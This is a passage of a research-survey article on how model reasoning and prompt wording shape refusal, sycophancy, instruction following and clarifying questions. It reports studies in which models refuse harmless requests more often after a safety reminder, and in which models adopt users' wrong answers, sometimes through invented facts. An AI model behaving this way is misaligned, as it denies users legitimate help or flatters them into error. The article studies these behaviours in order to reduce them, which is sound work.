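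Turning thinking on and off is a more direct test. Ri and colleagues generated 32 replies to each request in both conditions and recorded whether most were refusals. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Many requests are clear enough that thinking should not change the outcome. Where it did, it did not consistently improve the model's judgement. With thinking on, three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS refused both more often.

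Much of the apparent deliberation also came after the outcome was nearly settled. Between 15% and 34% of the thinking traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but about 74% of these switches happened when at least 95% of sampled replies already had the same outcome. The few switches that clearly affected the reply nearly always pushed it in the direction the text suggested, so the models can deliberate about safety but seldom do.

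Adding a short safety reminder at the start of the thinking reduced Olmo's compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31%, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 49%. The reminder made the model more likely to refuse without making it much better at telling when it should.

### When the thinking does decide

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that thinking can affect refusal, although the probe results might suggest that it never does. The study examined prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, depending on what it had written in its thinking. Once the thinking was complete, repeated replies hardly varied. The prompt was the same each time, so it can't have determined the outcome in these cases. Such prompts may be a minority, since the researchers chose them because their outcomes varied.

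Thinking can also weaken a desired tendency. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track the tendency to refuse while several reasoning models were thinking. In models with poor safety results, this tendency stayed about as strong as in safer models until the end of the thinking, then dropped sharply just before the reply. Cutting the thinking short reduced the drop and produced more refusals.

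Such probe results may not show when a model makes its decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that a probe could not predict a model's answer sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before, so a readable answer may only mean that the model is about to write it. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe predicted a model's decision to act or hold back no better than the text alone did until at least three quarters of the way through the model's thinking. At the end, the AUROC jumped to 0.976, which could reflect either a late decision or the conclusion the model had just written.

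An intervention gives stronger evidence that models make some decisions before they start thinking. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that before a model had written any thinking tokens, a probe could often predict whether it would call an external tool. Steering the model along the corresponding direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. In its thinking, the model then often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

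### Reasoning about a user's wrong answer

Reasoning has a clearer benefit when a user suggests a wrong answer. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, gave six older models multiple-choice questions with a wrong suggestion from either the user or "a Stanford professor". They asked for an immediate answer in one condition and step-by-step reasoning in the other. The table shows how often each model adopted the suggestion on questions it had answered correctly without it.

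| Model | User, immediate | User, reasoning | Professor, immediate | Professor, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it increased it. (As a reasoning model, o3-mini probably did some hidden thinking in both conditions.)

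Some of the reduction came from answers that matched neither the model's original answer nor the user's suggestion. With reasoning, Llama gave such answers in 31% to 37% of cases, compared with 4% to 5% without reasoning. In the five models that reasoning helped, agreement with the user fell by more percentage points on questions the model had originally got wrong, although Feng and colleagues write that reasoning protects correct answers more than incorrect ones. Reasoning seems to make models less likely to follow a suggestion whether or not their original answer was correct.

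When the models still agreed with the suggestion after reasoning, the reasoning often didn't show why. On factual questions, the most common pattern was reasoning that supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded in favour of the suggestion. Some reasoning reached the suggested answer through invented facts or arithmetic mistakes. On questions of opinion, the reasoning tended to list only the advantages of the suggested option. Successful corrections were also hard to spot, because the reasoning usually didn't mention the suggestion.

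Feng and colleagues tracked the margin between the original answer and the suggested one as three open-weight models reasoned. The margin moved gradually towards whichever answer the model eventually gave. They conclude that the prompt does not determine sycophancy in advance. Some of this movement was inevitable, because they had grouped the cases by whether the answer with reasoning differed from the immediate one. In all three models, though, asking for reasoning shifted the margin away from the suggestion before the model had written anything.

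### The sentence where a model gives in

*Sycophantic Anchors* looks for the sentence at which a reasoning model commits to a user's wrong answer. An anchor is a sentence that lowers the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points, measured by comparing 20 continuations from just before the sentence with 20 from just after it. In one conversation, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggests tidal waves as the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The model favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until its fifth sentence, where it brings up the village and leans towards tidal waves.

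In the model studied most closely, a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B, anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the thinking. At least one strong anchor appeared in 87% of the traces that ended by agreeing with the user, compared with 13% of those that ended correctly. The paper suggests that sycophancy requires the model to suppress its knowledge.

A simpler explanation is that most replies, 408 of 509, were correct. If the chance of a correct answer starts at 80%, a trace has to lose 80 points to end in a wrong answer but gain only 20 to end in a correct one. The number of anchors is also puzzling, because the study reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors but only 101 sycophantic replies, and a probability can't fall by 50 points more than twice without rising in between. Either the probability rose and fell many times, or the measurements are less reliable than they appear.

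In both this study and the one by Ri and colleagues, the model commits early in its thinking, but the results differ on whether probes can detect the commitment before the thinking starts. Probes at the end of the prompt predicted sycophancy with only 55% to 68% accuracy, while probes at the first thinking token predicted refusal much better. The prompts may explain the difference, because requests that a model might refuse range from harmless to plainly dangerous, while every prompt in the sycophancy study combined a question the model could usually answer with a wrong suggestion from the user.

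### Prior knowledge against reasoning

The best example of reasoning that overcomes a first inclination comes from a logic task. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied transitive inference, such as working out from "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than C" that A is larger than C. They gave language models statements about familiar things and asked questions that had to be answered from those statements. Some statements matched reality and others reversed it, for instance by making trucks larger than windmills.

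When the models answered immediately, their prior knowledge interfered. They were more accurate with true statements than with reversed ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and fact type. The interference tended to be worse where the model's knowledge of the real order was better. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on the reversed statements improved in 98 of the 110 combinations. Questions that required longer chains of statements also needed more reasoning tokens.

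Prior knowledge and reasoning appear to use largely separate parts of the network. In Qwen3 32B, Russin and colleagues erased the direction that encodes the real-world order of US states by population. The model became worse at comparing states from memory but not at reasoning from the statements. Disabling 32 attention heads that read the statements during reasoning had the opposite effect. The desired answer therefore had its own mechanism, which needed several steps, while the rival answer was available at once.

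### What makes reasoning reverse a first inclination

Reasoning seems most likely to reverse a first inclination when its steps produce a result that the model did not have at the start, as in a chain of comparisons or a multi-step calculation, because an opening can't settle an answer that the model has not yet worked out. In one test in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped models after each step of their reasoning and asked for the answer. After the first step, the models could give fewer than 4% of the answers that they eventually got right.

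A model's reasoning tends to support its first inclination unless a step produces a conflicting result. Deciding whether to refuse often involves no such step, so the model can write arguments for the side it already favours. A model may also leave out the step that would expose the problem. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested four models on sources with impossible statistics. The models trusted these sources about as much as sources with valid statistics, whether thinking was on or off.

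The length of the reasoning matters less than what it contains. When Ri and colleagues made models think past their natural stopping point, the pattern for refusals did not change. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that the length of the reasoning was only weakly and inconsistently related to sycophancy in models that handle images as well as text. These studies used different models and tasks, so they suggest this account but do not test it directly.

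When a model is asked "Who played Annie?", it helps for its thinking to start with a list of the films, which gives it a reason to ask which one the user means before it names anyone. If its thinking starts with "Aileen Quinn" instead, it may next check whether she starred in the 1982 film. She did, so the model will find nothing to correct.

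## What prompts can change

Every logit in a chat model's reply depends on the prompt, so the prompt's wording can affect which response tendencies compete, how strong each one is, and which one shapes the opening of the reply. The person writing the prompt can't change the model's weights and usually has no access to its internal state.

### Asking instead of telling

A user who writes "I believe that couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" gives the model an opinion to agree with. The user could raise the same issue without stating an opinion by asking "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" If stated opinions trigger sycophancy, the model should be less sycophantic when it answers the question.

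Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with 40 yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. None had a single correct answer. They turned each question into ten non-questions that varied in three ways:

- Certainty: a plain statement, a belief ("I believe") or a conviction ("I am convinced").
- Perspective: the belief or conviction belonged to "I" or to "the user".
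- Direction: the claim was affirmative or negative.

Plain statements have no perspective, so each question produced two statements, four beliefs and four convictions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each responded to all 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded every reply from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement, for a total between 0 and 15.

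Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and Dubois and colleagues report a gap of 24 percentage points between questions and non-questions. Most replies were mildly sycophantic, with a median score of 1. The table shows the estimates from their statistical model, in which a difference of 1 multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 2.7.

| Form of the input | Estimate |
|---|---|
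| Question | −2.93 |
| Plain statement | −0.14 |
| Belief | 0.72 |
| Conviction | 0.82 |

Non-questions averaged 0.59, which is 3.52 above the estimate for questions, so their odds of a higher sycophancy score were about 34 times as high. Rephrasing a plain statement as a belief multiplied the odds by 2.4, but rephrasing a belief as a conviction added little. First-person beliefs and convictions had about 1.2 times the odds of third-person ones.

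Some of the gap between questions and non-questions comes from how the researchers measured sycophancy. A reply can't agree excessively with someone who has stated no opinion, so replies to neutral questions would score low even if the model's position never changed. Tests with known correct answers would show whether phrasing a prompt as a question also makes replies more accurate.

Dubois and colleagues then had models turn statements into questions before answering. In the one-step version, the model began its reply by restating the user's statement as a question, then answered the question. In the two-step version, a separate model rewrote the statement, and the answering model received only the question. For comparison, they also prompted the model to repeat the statement unchanged and respond "without being sycophantic".

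| Instruction | Estimate | Odds of a higher score divided by |
|---|---|---|
| No measure against sycophancy | 1.13 | – |
| Respond "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| Rewrite as a question, one step | 0.16 | 2.6 |
| Rewrite as a question, two steps | −0.55 | 5.4 |

Both kinds of rewriting worked better than the direct instruction. Changing "I" to "the user" worked less well, dividing the odds by only 1.3.

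The comparison may be a little unfair to the direct instruction, because that prompt made the model begin its reply by repeating the user's claim, and the start of a reply influences the rest. Telling a model not to be sycophantic might work better without the repetition.

Rewriting a user's statement as a question can also remove information about the user. If "I am convinced that my medication isn't working" becomes "Is this medication effective?", the reply may not address the user's need for help. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what users mean and make replies less supportive. Users who rephrase their own opinions as questions can at least decide what to keep.

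### Habits that come from the system prompt

A rival tendency can also come from the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. In March 2026, users complained that ChatGPT was adding engagement bait to its replies, such as teasers meant to keep them talking, and some blamed reinforcement learning.

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* reports no engagement bait from models tested without a system prompt. GPT-5 models produced none in 450 replies to "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often led to engagement bait on the website, so the true rate is probably below 0.7%. Eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also produced none in 864 replies to a more varied set of questions.

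On the website, the behaviour seems to have disappeared from several models at once, between 16 and 17 March. A company can change a system prompt overnight, while retraining several models takes much longer. The post therefore infers that a system prompt change caused the problem. The post includes no test of the models with the system prompt ChatGPT was using at the time, which would have shown whether the engagement bait came back. The models on the website may also have differed from the ones tested.

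Even without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini had the milder habit of offering to do extra work, which it did in 71% of its replies, compared with 6% for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer who dislikes these offers has to add an instruction against them, whereas with engagement bait it makes sense to look first for something to delete from the system prompt.

Deleting instructions from a prompt doesn't always hurt performance. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The deleted instructions may still have affected behaviour that those evaluations don't measure, such as how often the model asks questions.

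### Telling a model what not to do

A prohibition usually has to name what it forbids. Having that name in the prompt can make related words more likely, even as the instruction makes them less likely.

Similarly, people told not to think about a white bear may think about it more. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati tested Llama 3.1 8B for this effect. They wrote 136 requests related to 17 concepts, such as "Describe an arctic environment" for the white bear, and added different instructions to each.

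| Added instruction | Replies that named the concept |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Include the concept | 48.3% |
| Don't mention the concept | 0% |
| Don't mention an unrelated concept | 12.3% |

Mentions fell from 10% to zero under the prohibition, but this may reflect which replies were counted rather than whether the prohibition worked. Ramnauth and Scassellati write that they excluded replies naming a forbidden concept from their analyses of prohibitions. If they did so here, the result had to be zero.

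The text still moved closer in meaning to the forbidden concept, but only by 0.012 on the study's similarity measure (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021). Probes also detected the concept much more easily when the prompt prohibited it than when the prompt didn't mention it.

Overall, the researchers found that forbidding a concept made it more active than never mentioning it, but less active than asking for it. This is not a true white bear effect, which would require the concept to be more detectable after a prohibition than after an instruction to include it.

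Telling a model to ignore something appeared to lower its accuracy in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models*. Teker, Xiao and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL 7B on 90 images of colour words, each printed in a different colour from the one it named. When a short prompt asked for the ink colour, the model answered correctly 60.0% of the time. When a longer prompt also told it to ignore the written word, it was correct only 31.1% of the time. They suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn the model's attention to it.

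Their tests of nine other wordings make this explanation less convincing. The table shows five of these wordings, slightly shortened. The tests also included ten images in which the word and colour matched.

| Wording | Mentions the written word | Ink colour reported |
|---|---|---|
| Name the colour of the ink, not the written word | Yes | 45% |
| Ink colour only | No | 24% |
| State the ink colour of the letters | No | 37% |
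| Identify only the colour of the ink | No | 88% |
| What is the colour of the letters? | No | 97% |

Neither the best nor the worst prompt mentioned the written word. Mentioning it may have done some harm, but other details of the wording clearly mattered at least as much, and it is hard to tell which ones. "State the ink colour of the letters" and "What is the colour of the letters?" mean the same thing, yet their results differ by 60 percentage points. Anyone who relies on an instruction like this should therefore test several versions.

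Prohibitions are most likely to fail when the model already has a strong tendency to do what they forbid, as Rana found with one-word answers. The curve Rana fitted to the results gives a failure rate of about 17% for a word the model would otherwise use half the time.

Forbidding a word that a model is unlikely to use may cause the model to use it. In 1,004 of Rana's prompts, the forbidden word had a probability below 20% before the instruction was added. Under greedy decoding, the model still used the word in 62 of these cases, and in those 62 the instruction had raised its probability by an average of 41 percentage points. Some increase was inevitable because these cases were selected for containing the word. But the instruction seems to have introduced some of the words, and there was little to gain from forbidding them because they were already unlikely.

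A prohibition is therefore most useful against something the model does fairly often but not nearly always. More capable models may follow prohibitions better, as GPT-5.1 did when Han told it to leave out caveats and next steps. Where possible, the prompt should also say what to do instead. Telling the model to rewrite opinions as questions worked, which is some evidence for this, because that instruction gave the model a specific action, while "without being sycophantic" only ruled something out.

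### Where to put an instruction

An instruction's effect can depend on its position in the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on classifying short texts by topic or sentiment. Some prompts kept the instruction next to the text, while another put the instruction first and asked for the answer only after the text.

Separating the instruction from the final request for an answer lowered accuracy in all ten model-task combinations, by 6 to 47 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy at classifying news items fell from 75% to 28%. The same change made little difference on two reasoning benchmarks. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest, but didn't test, that a model may treat a lone sentence as text to continue, whereas a longer question makes the task clear.

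Models also differ in which instructions in a list they follow best. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed instructions near the beginning more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better with later ones. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between position and compliance.

The choice between the system prompt and the user's message is just as hard to generalise about. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules about things like word counts and required phrases. With 160 rules, moving them from one location to the other helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one. In a sycophancy test in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), moving an instruction from the second turn to the first made Qwen2.5 3B give in to the user 14 percentage points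 more often and another small model 8 points less often. Only the 8-point decrease was statistically clear.

Since these effects vary so much, developers need to test positions on the model they use. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* likewise puts its advice on individual models before its general techniques.

The number of instructions matters more consistently. By the time Eliav's prompts contained 80 rules, no model followed all of them in any reply. This doesn't mean that the models ignored most of the rules. If a model follows each rule 97% of the time, and its failures are independent, the chance that it follows all 80 is

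0.97⁸⁰ ≈ 9%

If a developer cares mainly about one rule, such as when to ask a clarifying question, the relevant measurement is how often the model follows that rule when the prompt also contains all the other rules.

### Instructions that fade

An instruction can also have less effect as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models. The simulated users gave instructions about the form or style of the replies, such as a length limit, and then asked about everyday activities. A reply counted as correct only if it followed every instruction in force at that point.

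| Instructions | Average fall in accuracy by the last turn | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite performed best overall. The last row overstates how much the instructions faded, because the models had to follow one instruction at first and three by the end, which would have lowered the score even without fading.

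When the user replaced an instruction with a new one, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, though it then fell faster than before. The models could therefore still follow a recent instruction late in a long conversation. This suggests that repeating the original instruction should help, although replacing an instruction isn't the same as repeating it.

*DIAL* (2026), a study of steering, provides some evidence about repetition. When the user requested a trait only once, steering alone preserved it best over ten turns. When the user repeated the request every turn, combining prompting and steering worked best. Repeating an important instruction and starting a new conversation are both easy ways to keep the instruction recent, though repetition takes up space in every message.

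### Reasons before the answer

If a prompt asks for the answer first, the model must commit to one before it writes any reasoning, unless it has already used thinking tokens. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) examines a question that models often get wrong: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away? They should drive, because the car has to be there.

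Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking off, a ten-line prompt with instructions to work through the situation, task, action and result. The model answered correctly in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a later check. When Jo put the same four steps inside a job-interview assistant's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

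The longer prompt told the model to "lead with specifics", and Jo concludes that this made it answer before reasoning. One reply opened with the wrong answer, "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps and worked out the right answer, noting that the car had to be at the car wash.

That reply is a good illustration, but the experiment doesn't prove that the order caused all the failures. The longer prompt also told the model to speak as a job candidate and included many unrelated rules. A better test would remove only the instruction to lead with specifics and, ideally, use more than one question.

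Putting the reasons before the answer doesn't always help. On visual questions in *PRISM-Bench* (2025), it raised one model's score by almost 9 points, lowered another's by about 4 and left two about the same. Replies also took longer, and some reached the length limit before giving an answer. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that replies with the reasons first broke the required format more often, which made it harder for a program to extract the answer.

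For questions that only require recall, answering directly can work better than reasoning step by step. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the thinking version of a Qwen3 model begin its reasoning with the first few tokens of direct answers from the non-thinking version. The thinking version then tended to answer directly, and its accuracy on short factual questions rose from 18.9% to 20.7%. Its average reply shrank from 1,255 tokens to 891. The researchers used very few tokens to avoid giving away the answer, but those tokens may still have contained hints, since the version that wrote them was better at such questions.

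The model should therefore give its reasons before its answer when it has to work out something that could change that answer. But reasoning about whether to refuse a request, for example, often doesn't change the outcome.

A prompt can give a separate step to a behaviour that the model tends to skip. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) found that strong models such as o3 rarely asked about hidden problems in a task, even though the questions that models did ask were usually accurate. The paper also tested a prompt that required a clarifying question before anything else, but this forces the model to ask even when everything is clear. A better first step is to have the model judge whether a question is needed, for example by deciding whether the user's request has more than one plausible meaning.

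### Separate calls

A developer can also give each step its own call to the model. Each call contains only the text the developer includes, so the developer can leave out anything that would trigger a rival tendency. This may be why the two-step rewriting in *Ask Don't Tell*, which kept the user's opinion from the answering model, worked better than the one-step version.

Checking a draft in a separate call has a similar rationale, because the conversation that produced the draft may bias the model towards approving it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them either in the conversation that produced them or in a new one containing only the finished work.

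| Review | Planted errors found | Reported errors that were planted | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The F1 score combines the other two measures and is high only when both are high. A review in a new conversation was clearly better than a second review in the same conversation, but not clearly better than a single review in the same conversation (p = 0.26). Song originally reported that it was also better than the single review, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run with unreliable records.

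All three methods missed more than 70% of the planted errors. Most of the errors they reported weren't planted, although some may have been genuine mistakes. On this evidence, a separate check is worth an extra call mainly when the model has already reviewed its work once.

### Rewriting a prompt for clarifying questions

Suppose a developer runs a film information service with this system prompt:

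> Answer film questions directly and concisely. Do not make assumptions. Ask for clarification if needed.

A user asks, "Who played Annie?", and the model names Aileen Quinn. In the prompt, "directly" encourages the model to answer at once, and "Do not make assumptions" doesn't explain what to do instead. "If needed" doesn't specify when a clarifying question is needed, and nothing in the prompt makes the model consider other versions of the film before it starts its answer.

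A prompt that pushes a model harder to ask questions could easily make it ask unnecessary ones. Zhao and colleagues wrote a weak and a strong version of such a prompt for their benchmark. The weak version invites the model to "feel free to ask" if it needs more information, while the strong version tells it that the query is probably incomplete and that it must ask before answering. "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?" is already complete, so the strong version would be false, and a model that followed it would have to invent something to ask.

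Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* suggests a more useful test. Its example prompt for software projects has Claude interview the user about anything ambiguous, one question at a time, and "prioritize questions where my answer would change the architecture". In the film service, the equivalent is for the model to ask for clarification only when the user's question could mean different things that have different answers.

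The rewrite uses two calls. The first one decides whether to ask:

> Check whether this film question needs clarification.
>
> 1. List the films, versions or people it could plausibly refer to, using only the conversation and the database entries provided.
> 2. If there is only one possibility, or the answer is the same for all of them, write CLEAR.
> 3. Otherwise, write one short question that names the possibilities.
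>
> Example: "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?" is CLEAR. For "Who played Annie?", ask whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version.

If the result is CLEAR, the program sends the original question to a second call with the instruction "Answer this film question concisely". Otherwise, it removes the list and shows the user the clarifying question.

In the first call, the model has to look for other meanings before naming an actress, and CLEAR gives it an acceptable alternative to asking. The database entries are there because models sometimes invent different versions of a film to explain their uncertainty, as Baan and colleagues found. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which tells the model to write either CLEAR or a single clarifying question and to rely only on the conversation and the retrieved documents.

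That prompt also includes an instruction to describe each option when two or three are plausible, but Ta and colleagues discourage listing every possible meaning before asking. For *Annie*, three dates are short enough to include. A reply that named all three actresses would be even quicker for the user, and a developer who preferred that could change step 3.

The extra call adds cost and delay to every question, including the many that are already clear. Asking the model to look for ambiguity may also make it see ambiguity where there is none. GPT-4.1 labelled about half of Su and Cardie's clear questions ambiguous, so the developer should measure how often the new prompt makes this mistake before using it.

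### Measuring false alarms

The test needs both ambiguous and clear questions. The most useful clear questions are specific versions of the ambiguous ones, such as "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?", because they differ only in the detail that removes the ambiguity. The developer should also include ordinary questions from real users, and should leave out any question used to develop the prompt.

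The rate of clarifying questions alone can be misleading. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods with similar rates on vague requests can differ substantially in how well they judge when to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) therefore uses the difference between two rates:

selectivity = share of ambiguous questions where the model asks − share of clear questions where it asks

Suppose the developer tests three prompts and gets these results. (The numbers are invented.)

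| Prompt | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| "You must ask a clarifying question first" | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| Rewrite | 70% | 12% | 58 points |

The model almost never asks a clarifying question with the original prompt and almost always asks one with the prompt that always demands it, but its selectivity is the same with both. Only the rewritten prompt makes the model distinguish well between ambiguous and clear questions.

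The scoring should count only genuine clarifying questions, because *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes models that asked a question and then answered it themselves, or merely restated the user's request. The developer should also check whether the final answers improve. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, GPT-5.2 asked questions in more than twice as many sessions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3% of them, compared with 11% for Claude. The models differed in other ways, so the questions may not have caused the gap in success rates.

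Even a selective prompt can produce mostly needless questions if few users are ambiguous. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions to the film service need clarification. With the invented rates for the rewrite, the model would ask

0.70 × 50 = 35 useful questions

0.12 × 950 = 114 needless questions

More than three quarters of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Useful questions would outnumber unnecessary ones only if the false alarm rate were below 35/950, or about 3.7%.

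A small test can't measure a rate that low precisely. With 200 clear questions, an estimate near 3.7% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 2% or 6%. With 1,000 clear questions, the standard error falls to 0.6 points.

The acceptable rate also depends on how serious each mistake is. At 12%, the rewrite produces about 3.3 needless questions for each useful one. That may be reasonable if a wrong answer would lead a user to buy the wrong film, but probably not if the user only wants to settle a quiz question.
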